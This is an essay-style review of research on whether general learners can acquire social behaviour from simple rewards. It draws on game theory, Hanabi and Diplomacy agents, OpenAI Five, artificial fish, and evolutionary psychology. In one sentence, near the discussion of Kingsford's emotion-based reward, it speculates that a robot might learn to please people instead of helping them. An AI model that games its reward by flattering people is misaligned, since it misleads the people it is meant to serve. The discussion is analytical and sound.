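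### A repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of favours and cheating. Suppose the newcomer and a neighbour regularly exchange help, and at each meeting both decide at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. The table uses payoffs from Kleiman-Weiner, with the newcomer's first.

| | He cooperates | He cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
| She cheats | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

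At any single meeting, cheating earns her 1 point more than cooperating would if he cooperates, and 5 more if he cheats. A learner that counts only immediate reward will therefore always cheat. But suppose the neighbour plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at the first meeting and then copying her previous move. Over twenty meetings, constant cheating earns her 8 + 19 × 4 = 84 points, and constant cooperation earns 140.

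She doesn't need much patience to prefer cooperation. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 7/(1 − γ) and cheating forever is worth 8 + 4γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is worth more whenever γ is above 1/4.

Patience isn't enough, however, if she has no memory. Suppose she tries both options at random, equally often, and keeps one running estimate of each option's value. Because the neighbour copies her previous move, he cooperates half the time whichever option she tries next. Cooperating then earns her 3 points on average and cheating earns her 6. Without memory, she can't distinguish a meeting that follows cooperation from one that follows cheating. Counting future rewards therefore adds the same amount to both estimates, and cheating looks better at any discount factor.

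To discover the value of reciprocity, she has to keep track of what she did to him last time. With γ at 0.9, the best she can expect from each choice is:

| | Cooperate now | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperated last time | 70 | 63.8 |
| She cheated last time | 62 | 59.8 |

She should cooperate in both situations, even though after cheating she must first accept a payoff of −1 to repair the relationship.

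She may have trouble finding this out by trial and error. Suppose she and the neighbour have been cheating each other at every meeting and getting 4 points each. If she cooperates once and then goes back to cheating, she gets −1 and then 8, a total of 7. Two more rounds of cheating would have earned her 8, so the experiment looks like a failure. She has to cooperate at least twice in a row to gain from it, and if she experiments with one move in ten, that will happen about once in a hundred meetings.

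She also doesn't know what kind of neighbour she has. He might be a saint, who cooperates whatever she does, or a grudger, who cooperates until she cheats him once and then always cheats her. As long as she cooperates, she can't tell either of them from a tit-for-tat player. With a hundred meetings left, testing a saint by cheating him would gain her up to 100 points, since she could go on cheating him, while testing a grudger would lose her 296. If her neighbour must be one or the other, the test is worthwhile only if she thinks a saint is at least about three times as likely as a grudger.

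### Learning among many other learners

Each additional person multiplies the number of possible outcomes. If ten villagers in a quarrel each have three options, their choices can combine in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. With ten options each, there are ten billion combinations. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call this growth the curse of multiagents. Most earlier methods with guarantees for games with many players needed a number of trials that grew at least in proportion to the number of combinations.

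V-learning avoids this by having each agent ignore the combinations. The agent stores one value for each situation, and adjusts how often it takes each of its own actions using a method that works reasonably well even if an opponent is choosing the payoffs. If every agent does this independently, the number of rounds they need grows at most roughly in proportion to

H⁵ × S × A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in a round, S the number of situations, A the largest number of actions open to any one agent, and ε the error they will accept. In the village quarrel, A is 3, and the 59,049 combinations no longer matter. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) reports a similar result for two players, and shows that no method can avoid growth in proportion to the larger player's number of actions.

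The improvement depends on accepting a weaker kind of solution. In a Nash equilibrium, each player acts independently and nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. In a correlated equilibrium, the players may follow a shared signal, as drivers follow traffic lights, and nobody can gain by disobeying an instruction after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that nobody can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal, so some players might still gain by disobeying particular instructions.

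V-learning reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium within the number of rounds given by the formula. Reaching a full correlated equilibrium takes more rounds, with A² replacing A in the formula. V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. For games in general, computing a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method, even when the game lasts a single move. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) studies games where each player's reward depends on their own action and some total of everyone else's actions, as the price of fish depends on the whole village's catch. It also guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium and leaves Nash equilibrium for future work.

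Learning among many other learners is therefore not hopeless in principle, but the newcomer can't rely on these guarantees. They apply when all the players run the algorithm, and her neighbours don't. The formula also still depends on the number of situations, which becomes enormous if a situation includes what everyone has done to everyone else. Most importantly, V-learning guarantees that the players will reach some equilibrium together, but the villagers reached theirs before she came.

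### Conventions

However much a newcomer knows about human nature, she can't work out some local customs without watching or asking. In one village, people repay a favour the same week, and anyone slower is called a sponger. In another, repaying quickly means that you want nothing more to do with the person. Both customs are stable because anyone who breaks the local one suffers for it.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever, and both get 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, they match one time in ten. If a match on one lever is worth only 0.9 points, both can reason that it is the only one that stands out, and choose it. Reasoning can therefore settle some conventions, but only when one option differs from the rest in some way that both strangers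 can see.

In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the copies soon settle on one of the levers that give a reward of 1 and score perfectly. They get no evidence that their choice was arbitrary. A separately trained pair will usually settle on a different lever, in which case an agent from one pair will score nothing with an agent from the other.

Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory, now Meta AI, found the same problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by controlling 18, but usually needs temporary allies to do so. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

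Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games or rewards for intermediate steps. In a two-player version, where alliances are impossible, it beat leading human players, averaging 78% after an adjustment for luck. The researchers then tested single agents in the full game, each against six copies of another agent. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%.

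| One agent | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The most telling results are in the last two rows. Two agents trained by the same method from different random starting points each did well among their own copies but badly among copies of the other. DORA had learned to play Diplomacy well with a particular group. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the game has several incompatible equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone might never reach superhuman play in the full game.

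Their next agent, Diplodocus, used human examples throughout its training. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the method gives each simulated player the objective

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how far the player's policy is from one that imitates people, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Diplodocus modeled other players with a range of values for λ, some of them high, and used a low one itself. It therefore predicted that others would behave roughly like people while it searched for the best response. Training that started from human examples but lacked this continuing penalty worked less well, because the agent drifted away from human play during training.

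Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The researchers warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer, and suggests that DORA did worse because it lacked knowledge of how people play.

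The same problem arises in Hanabi, a card game with no competition. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play the cards in order for a shared score of up to 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that self-play agents easily invent private codes, such as hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card.

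Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by the same self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint that meant "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a code based on particular colours stops working. This raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict whether cards were playable. They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The test was small, but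 people scored higher with the other-play agent in 15 of 20 comparisons using the same deck, and lower in three. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that in three-player games, other-play agents still averaged 23.98 among themselves but 17.36 with separately trained partners. Its own method narrowed this gap.

An agent that starts with the wrong convention could in principle learn a partner's. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paired trained Hanabi agents with new partners whose policies stayed fixed. The agents kept learning, but needed millions of games to adapt. One million games is nearly fourteen times the newcomer's 73,000 encounters, and her partners would also be learning.

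She could learn faster if she already knew the thousand conventions a village might follow. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could then identify the right one. The Hanabi agents had no such list, and Nekoei and colleagues point out that nothing in the agents' earlier training had taught them to adapt quickly.

Most of these results are now dated, and later agents in both games draw much more on human experience. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for Diplomacy and report that it outperformed Cicero, an earlier Meta agent, with 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the version with negotiation without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and larger models played better. These gains in sample efficiency don't count the text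 the models had already been trained on, which includes a great deal about how people bargain and betray each other.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues still described playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as an unsolved problem in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They built artificial partners from more than 147,000 human games on a website whose players share a written set of conventions. In the two-player games they released, people averaged 23.4 points out of 25. Even human experts evidently rely on shared conventions rather than working out new ones with every partner.

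Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in groups of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, against roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. But when different models played together, their score didn't collapse as the self-play agents' had; it fell between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself. This is probably because the models had all learned from human writing, and so shared more expectations than agents that had each invented their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

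### What makes social learning easier

Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy leave out much of what helps people learn. Nobody can frown at a bad hint or ask what it meant. In the village, a neighbour's face usually shows within seconds how they feel about a request. This gives the learner something like the step-by-step signal that made the combination lock easy, although people sometimes hide annoyance or fake approval.

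Roles also recur. If the newcomer learned about 50 neighbours separately and needed ten encounters with each, she would need 500 encounters. If the neighbours fell into five roles, such as helper, teacher or rival, and she could recognise the roles, 50 encounters might be enough. *Social Concepts Simplify Complex Reinforcement Learning* reports four online experiments with 577 American adults. Familiar social concepts led people to generalise more, and faster, from rewarding experiences. People seemed to attach the reward directly to the role, so after good experiences with helpers they favoured a stranger they knew was a helper. This takes less effort than working out how each new person is likely to behave.

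They did this even when the roles had nothing to do with how the task worked. The shortcut can therefore mislead, as when someone distrusts every harbourmaster because of one. The participants were adults who had known these concepts for years, so the experiments show how much role concepts speed up learning, but not how a child gets them.

More general ideas can further reduce the experience a learner needs. Tit-for-tat is a rule for one game, so a learner that has mastered it still doesn't know what to do when the options change. Kleiman-Weiner simulated a world in which every interaction was new, with different numbers of players, available actions and payoffs, and no action carried a label such as "cooperate". One agent might be able to give up 1 point so that another gained 3, while the next had to choose which of two others to help.

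His agents used these losses and gains to infer what others valued, and preferred to help those who followed the same principle they did. Suppose the newcomer thinks a neighbour is equally likely to be a reciprocator or selfish, and that when helping takes little effort, reciprocators help nine times in ten and selfish people one time in ten. If she sees him help once, she should raise the chance that he is a reciprocator to 90%, and if she sees him help again, to almost 99%. She can learn this by watching him help somebody else, without risking a secret or cheating anyone.

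In the simulations, this strategy allowed cooperation to evolve even though no interaction was repeated. It also did better than tit-for-tat and the other standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In experiments with people, anonymous partners reciprocated even when the game changed after every interaction. They could also tell from a single ambiguous move whether someone meant to cooperate or compete.

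This is good evidence that social learning can be fast once a learner has the right abstractions. But Kleiman-Weiner gave his agents the ability to reason about other minds and a general way of weighing others' welfare. Simulated natural selection then favoured agents that had both. No agent had to discover either from a simple reward during its own lifetime.

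## What have machines learned about social life from a simple reward, and at what cost?

Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained artificial agents on social tasks without showing them how people behave. They put the agents in a simulated world with other agents, gave them a reward and left them to learn. These experiments can test whether a simple reward favours social behaviour and whether a general learner finds that behaviour. Several papers give enough detail to estimate how much experience the learning took. In nearly every case, though, the researchers supplied something besides the reward.

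### Team games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only what is near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself and in April 2019 became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esport. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned.

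It learned to concentrate the team's resources in the strongest characters, as human teams do, leaving less for the others for the good of the team. This looks like social skill, but it took no trust or persuasion, because copies of a single network controlled all five characters and saw almost the same information. The newcomer in the fishing village would be in a similar position if she had to cooperate only with copies of herself.

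The reward wasn't simple either. The designers wanted the system to win, but they also rewarded or penalised events along the way, such as collecting resources or a character dying. They chose these signals using their knowledge of the game, and report that they were important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for buying equipment and used only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

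OpenAI Five learned from about 2 million frames every 2 seconds, over 180 days of training. If a frame means one decision, which covers 0.133 seconds of play, the total is about 65,000 years of continuous play. If it means one frame of the game's animation, the total is about 16,000 years. The designers changed the system many times during training, so some of this play went into developing it. A second agent, trained from scratch with the finished design, used about a fifth of the computing and beat the original in over 98% of games. A fifth of the lower total is still more than 3,000 years.

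All that practice taught the system to plan minutes ahead. A trained agent improved when Berner and colleagues made it consider rewards further in the future, up to 6 to 12 minutes, the longest horizons they tried. That is much shorter than the three years between the careless remark at a wedding and the loan its speaker lost because of it.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested a simple reward more directly. In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Each game involved thousands of actions but gave them only one result.

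The researchers therefore trained 30 agents together, each with its own internal reward, which had adjustable weights for 13 events such as picking up a flag. As the agents learned from these rewards, a slower process replaced those that did badly with copies of better ones and altered the copies, including their reward weights. Early in training, the weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it fell, and the penalty for letting the opponents score doubled.

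The agents learned to defend their base, to wait in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear and, for a while, to follow a teammate who was carrying one. They won more often than strong human players, partly because they aimed more accurately, but they still won more often when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. They also played well with unfamiliar teammates, including people, which the Hanabi agents trained by self-play had failed to do. Practising with many different partners probably helped, though Capture the Flag also depends less on exact conventions than Hanabi does.

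Training lasted 450,000 games, or 4.3 years of continuous play. At sixteen hours a day, that would take 6.4 years, which fits into a childhood. But each agent needed 29 others to play with, and its internal reward came from selection among them. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can acquire teamwork within a lifetime if selection has already shaped its rewards, but it is evidence against a lone learner doing so when winning is its only reward.

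Hide-and-seek has a simpler objective. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of hiders and seekers compete in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and the seekers then learned to use the ramps to get over obstacles. The researchers found six such phases, each with a new strategy that the other team had to adapt to. They call this process an autocurriculum because the competitors set one another the increasingly hard tasks that a teacher would otherwise have to design.

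This is good support for the claim that a general learner eventually finds complex strategies, given enough experience. But most of the strategies involved boxes and ramps, and a seeker can use a ramp without working out what anybody believes or wants. In all of these games, the players also know from the rules which side they are on, whereas the newcomer has to work out who her allies are, and they may change sides.

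### Fish that preferred their own group

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, used a reward unrelated to winning or to other agents. They modelled their experiment on a 2004 study in which researchers raised zebrafish for several months with companions of one of two colourings. When later given a choice, the zebrafish preferred fish with the colouring they had grown up with, regardless of their own.

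McGraw and colleagues created four orange and four blue artificial fish, and raised each colour in its own plain white tank. Each fish saw through a small forward-facing camera. At each step it could swim forward or stay still, and turn left, turn right or keep its direction. The researchers didn't program the fish to recognise or like other fish.

Its only reward was surprise. One network turned each camera image into a shorter description. It learned to do this by comparing two successive images and working out which movement the fish had made between them, which made it concentrate on things that the fish could affect. Another network took the current description and the fish's movement, and predicted the next description. The reward was

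difference between the predicted and the actual next description

so a fish earned very little by looking at a blank wall.

Each fish trained for a million steps. The researchers then switched off its learning and placed it between two shoals, one of each colour, in 1,000 trials. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five spent more than 90% of their time there, but the other three spent only 55% to 63%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because even if the five had never left the familiar shoal, the average for all eight would be about 85%. All eight had the same learning method and differed only in their random starting settings and their experiences in the tank. In another experiment, the researchers put all eight in one tank, and every fish stayed closer to its own group.

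McGraw and colleagues explain why a reward for surprise led the fish to prefer familiar company. In a plain tank, the other fish were the hardest things to predict, so each fish learned to seek them out, and the habit remained after learning stopped. The researchers think that if learning had continued, the fish would have kept looking for new surprises and probably wouldn't have preferred their own group. They compare the cut-off to imprinting, in which a young animal forms a lasting attachment during a short period after birth.

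The researchers therefore helped the fish by raising them in a tank with almost nothing else to look at and by stopping their learning at a suitable time. A real stream has ripples, insects and moving plants. If the explanation is right, an artificial fish raised beside an unpredictable flickering light might come to prefer the light.

McGraw and colleagues rightly call their result an existence proof that grouping can come from general learning methods. They also suggest that evolution would not have needed to find special mechanisms for social behaviour. That is more doubtful, because real fish may not use the method that is enough in a plain tank, and it may not be enough in a stream.

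Grouping is also much simpler than forming alliances. A fish can join its group by recognising a colour and swimming towards it. The reward comes at every step, so credit assignment is hardly a problem, and during the choice test the two shoals didn't respond to the fish. The fish never had to remember a favour or guess a motive. Something similar might explain why the newcomer sits next to people who remind her of home, but it wouldn't help her decide which of the two families to support.

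### Learning whom to learn from

The newcomer could avoid much trial and error by watching people who already know the village. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that in most circumstances a general learner doesn't discover this for itself, even though copying an expert brings more reward.

Their agents moved around a grid with three identical goal tiles, which they had to visit in a hidden order. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and 1 for each further tile in the right order, but lost 1.5 for each mistake. Experts moved around the same grid. Every agent gradually turned from red to blue as it earned rewards, and back to red when it made a mistake, so a learner could see who was doing well.

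Ordinary reinforcement learning agents visited one tile and stopped. They did this in every run, even with experts in view. Ndousse and colleagues trace the failure to the way such agents learn. Under the policy gradient method, the size of each update depends on

Σₜ (direction that makes action aₜ more likely) × Rₜ

where Rₜ is the total reward that follows the action. Suppose an agent watches an expert unlock a door but earns nothing itself. Every Rₜ is zero, so the whole sum is zero, and the agent learns nothing from what it saw.

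The researchers then also trained the agents to predict what they would see next. An expert's unexpected move now produced a prediction error, which changed the agent even when it received no reward. In most runs, the agents that made predictions eventually outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert found the right order and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed that expert. A few runs still failed completely.

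Learning to predict isn't a specifically social ability, so these agents still count as general learners, and they still had one simple reward. The result supports the argument that a learner can get much more from watching than from its own successes and failures. But prediction alone wasn't enough, because when mistakes carried no penalty, the agents had no reason to rely on experts and didn't learn to. The experts had needed a curriculum in which penalties rose gradually. The changing colours also showed which agents were successful, and Ndousse and colleagues leave to later work the question of how a learner could judge success without those colours.

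The skill carried over to new places. The agents followed an expert through a maze they had never seen. But agents that always trained with experts became dependent on them and did worse alone. Mixing in solitary practice corrected this, and the resulting agents did better alone than agents that had only practised alone.

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) studied how agents choose what to copy. Their task resembles adjusting a fishing boat with 15 switches, which have 32,768 possible combinations. The best setting for one switch depends on several others. In each round of training, 100 agents spent 200 steps looking for good combinations. At each step, an agent saw the settings and scores of three others, and its reward was its own score.

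At first the agents ignored one another. After about 1,500 rounds they began to copy the most common setting, and by about 2,500 they were copying the most successful one. Later they learned to copy only when another agent was doing better, and otherwise to try something at random. This final strategy scored an average of 83.0, against 77.5 for the best of 12 standard strategies.

Ha and Jeong helped the agents by giving them unlabelled information about how common each setting was and how the scores ranked. Without the rankings, the agents needed far more training. The agents also needed new problems in every round, because with only a few fixed problems they learned a particular answer instead of how to learn from others.

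Ha and Jeong describe the final strategy as long-term cooperation, because an agent that tries something new may find a setting that everybody can copy. However, all 100 agents used the same policy. When it shifted towards exploration, they all explored, so no agent could just copy while the others took the risks, as a person in a village could.

*Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) measures how quickly rules for copying emerge. In a village version of the model, two fishermen choose between two bays each morning. Each has a strong or weak hint about which bay is better, and the one who leaves later sees where the other went. A fisherman gains 1 point for choosing the better bay and loses 1 for choosing the other.

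If both bays are equally likely to be the better one and the hints aren't too reliable, the later fisherman learns to follow a strong hint but to abandon a weak one when the other boat has gone the opposite way. He learns this rule from the points, without anyone programming it into him. Across the conditions that Barfuss and colleagues tried, learners in pairs earned up to 14% more than those learning alone. If one bay is usually better, the fisherman learns more complicated rules, such as copying only when a weak hint favours the bay that is usually worse.

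How quickly a learner settles on a rule depends on whether it has an internal model of its world, which lets it work out the expected result of a choice in situations it rarely meets. Learners with a model took between ten and several thousand steps, while learners without one took between a hundred and 100,000. Two learners with a model were generally about twice as fast together as one alone, but two without a model were about half as fast as one alone. Even so, pairs without a model reached most of a solitary learner's reward in about the same time as the solitary learner.

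These steps can't be converted into mornings at sea, because at each step the researchers calculated the exact average result of every choice, which a real fisherman could only estimate from many mornings. They also gave some learners a perfect model of their surroundings from the start. The doubling of speed depends partly on their assumption that waiting for the other boat takes no time, which they represented by doubling the rewards. Barfuss and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules for social learning can arise quickly within a lifetime. Their results support this for a learner that already understands its surroundings, but don't show how long it takes to gain that understanding.

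Ndousse and colleagues and Barfuss and colleagues used very different methods, but both found that a learner benefits more from other agents if it can predict its world. However, neither experiment gave any agent a reason to mislead the learner, and the neighbour who tells the unflattering story about the harbourmaster may have such a reason.

### The experience compared

The table sets these amounts beside the lifetime budget of 420 million waking seconds, or 73,000 encounters that matter, over twenty years.

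| Agents | Reward | Experience | Share of a twenty-year budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Winning, plus events along the way | 16,000 to 65,000 years of play | 1,200 to 4,900 times the waking time |
| Capture the Flag agents | 13 events, with weights selected for winning | 450,000 games | About a third of the waking time |
| Artificial fish | Surprise | 1 million steps each | About 28 hours, at ten steps a second |
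| Agents that followed experts | Visiting tiles in the right order | 1.5 million episodes | 20 times the encounters |
| Agents that copied settings | Own score | 114 million choices, pooled from 100 agents | 1,560 times the encounters |

The comparison is rough, because a choice of settings is a much smaller event than a quarrel and because the 30 Capture the Flag agents, if they all played equally, together used about ten times a person's waking time. Still, the amount of experience needed clearly doesn't rise steadily with how social the behaviour is. The fish needed little because they got a reward at every step and had only one simple thing to learn.

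These totals also depend on the particular methods used, and a general learner may need far less. The designers of OpenAI Five could generate new games easily, so they had little reason to economize on experience. Early in training, using each piece of data two or three times made learning about half as fast, and using it eight times could prevent the system from becoming competent at all. A person, by contrast, can go over the same argument for weeks and still learn from it.

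The table includes only agents that were not trained on human writing, so it leaves out the Diplomacy and Hanabi players built on language models.

### When the partners are real people

Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any contest between two teams if a computer can run hundreds of thousands of simulations of it at once. However, Kingsford (2022) points out in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* that engineers can simulate a robot but not the people it will deal with.

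If a robot needed 450,000 five-minute conversations, as many as the games in Capture the Flag, it would take almost 13 years at eight hours a day, and somebody would have to talk to it the whole time. A company could divide the conversations among a thousand robots, pool what they learned and finish in five days, but a child can't divide up its learning this way. People also remember how a robot treated them, so its conversations can't each start afresh as games do.

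Researchers can build artificial stand-ins for people from records of human games, as Dizdarević and colleagues did for Hanabi. A learner can then practice easily with the stand-ins, but the quality of the records limits how good they are, and people first have to play all the recorded games.

Kingsford sees three ways to give robots social skills. Engineers can design the behaviour by hand. They can reward a robot for completing tasks with people and hope that it picks up social skills, but then it has to learn what people evolved as well as what they learn individually. Or they can give it rewards modelled on the social responses that evolution gave people. He prefers this last approach because he thinks learning from task rewards alone would take too much experience, and designing behaviour by hand might commit the robot to its designers' idea of good behaviour. He takes it as clear, without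 demonstrating it, that children don't get enough experience to learn social skills from scratch.

His proposed reward combines estimates of the emotion in people's faces and voices:

r = k_face(w_face · x_face) + k_voice(w_voice · x_voice)

Each x is a list of scores for emotions such as happiness and anger. The weights w represent how good or bad each emotion is, and each k sets how much faces or voices count. A smile gives the robot feedback within seconds, as a neighbour's expression does for the newcomer. The robot would keep a general learning method, but its reward would no longer be simple. It might also learn to please people instead of helping them.

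Kingsford tested whether the formula could tell good social situations from bad ones. The system identified emotions correctly in 69% of faces but only about a third of voices. People also rated 437 ten-second YouTube clips by how desirable it would be for a robot to have caused each scene. The formula's rewards had a correlation of 0.49 with these ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The system often misclassified excitement as fear or anger. Pandemic restrictions prevented Kingsford from running experiments with robots and people, so the study doesn't establish whether a robot with this reward would learn faster.

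## Why would evolution not install reproductive success as the only goal?

Kingsford wanted to give his robot rewards modelled on the social responses that evolution gave people. People want many things for their own sake, including food, warmth and praise, and some want no children. This is odd if a general learner can do so much with one reward. Natural selection favours whatever raises fitness, so the obvious single reward for an animal is fitness itself. With that reward, the newcomer in the fishing village would have been born wanting only to pass on her genes, and would have worked out from that whose favours to return and which family to join.

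The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that no animal could learn what it needs from a reward for fitness. Computer scientists later found that even a learner that can observe its fitness perfectly may leave more offspring if it pursues a different goal.

### Why fitness is hard to learn from

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) gives three arguments that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms, which treat every subject alike, could not have evolved.

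The first reason is that no single sign of success indicates fitness in every part of life, because what counts as a mistake differs from one part to another. For a woman in a band of hunter-gatherers, sleeping with her brother would be a mistake, but so would refusing to help him when he needed it badly and she could easily spare the effort. If she learned from the first mistake to avoid him, and so didn't help him, she would be worse off. In a trade, the mistake is to give something and get nothing back.

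The second reason is that nobody can observe how an act affects her fitness. The effect may take generations to appear, and she has to decide now. Their main example is helping relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread if

C < relatedness × B

where C is the cost to the helper's own reproduction and B is the benefit to the relative's. Relatedness is the chance that the relative shares the tendency, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost the woman 3 units and bring him 4. Because 3 is more than half of 4, she shouldn't help. Nothing about her brother's appearance tells her so, and nothing she sees afterwards will tell her whether she helped too much.

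Her family won't tell her the right rule either. Her brother benefits from her help whenever his gain is more than half her cost, and 4 is more than 1.5. Their mother is equally related to both children, so she benefits whenever his gain is more than his sister's cost, and 4 is more than 3. Both of them have reason to teach her the wrong rule. Natural selection can still produce the right tendency, because people who have it leave more descendants over thousands of generations.

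The third reason is that a person has too many possible courses of action to compare them all before acting. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, imagine somebody who picks one of 100 actions every minute. There are 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six, and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. Most long sequences of behaviour would soon be fatal.

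### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides argue that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. An adaptation-executer does what such features lead it to do, whether or not this helps it reproduce today.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They would ask why people have a taste for salt, and how that taste helped people who needed salt but could rarely get it, whereas someone who thinks of Susan as a fitness-maximizer would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Susan's own goal is a tasty egg. Similarly, they expect people to have inherited goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but not the goal of having as many offspring as possible.

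A motive that usually served reproduction can fail to do so when circumstances change. Tooby and Cosmides's *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* discusses unrelated children who grew up together on a kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement. As adults they tended to avoid sex with one another, probably because people lose sexual interest in anyone they grew up with. That loss of interest would usually have prevented incest when the children who grew up together were siblings, but in a communal nursery it also applies to unrelated children. Someone who pursued fitness itself would have had no reason to avoid these partners.

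In the same paper, Tooby and Cosmides say that a general-purpose maximizer of fitness is impossible even in principle. This claim is too strong if it means that nothing could have fitness as its goal. A person can decide to have as many children as possible, and a programmer can make an artificial agent's reward equal to its fitness.

The claim is stronger if it is about learning. Suppose a woman could have anywhere from 0 to 15 surviving children. The final count would give her at most 4 bits of information about how well she had lived, and it would come too late to use. She would also have to divide the credit among 73,000 encounters.

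This does not rule out every simple reward. Status, for instance, is fairly easy to observe, since the newcomer can tell within weeks whether more people greet her or ask her opinion. But a person who cared only about status would have little reason to feed a baby at night with nobody watching. Status can stand in for fitness in only part of life, so a person would need other rewards for the rest.

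### Specialised rewards or specialised reasoning?

Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms. But they also write that, to behave flexibly, an animal needs something that sets a target, such as finding food, something that works out which response will reach it, and the ability to carry out that response. This weakens their conclusion, because evolution could have supplied many targets and left a single general learner to work out how to reach them.

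The argument about mistakes concerns the targets of learning. One learning method can use pain from a burn, pleasure from praise and disgust at incest, because it updates values in the same way whatever the source of the reward. The argument also depends on the next one, because if the hunter-gatherer could observe her fitness, she could use that one measure to recognize that sleeping with her brother and refusing to help him were both mistakes.

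The argument about what nobody can observe is also mostly about targets. Hamilton's rule could be part of the reward if a brother's gain felt half as good as one's own. A general learner with that reward could work out for herself whether to lend her brother a net, but she would still need some way to tell who he is, so this reward requires a little specialised perception. Fear of snakes is a less clear case. Cosmides and Tooby point out that a person can be wary of snakes without ever seeing anyone die of a bite. She might have been born with the fear, which would be part of the reward, or with the belief that snakes are dangerous, which would be a prior.

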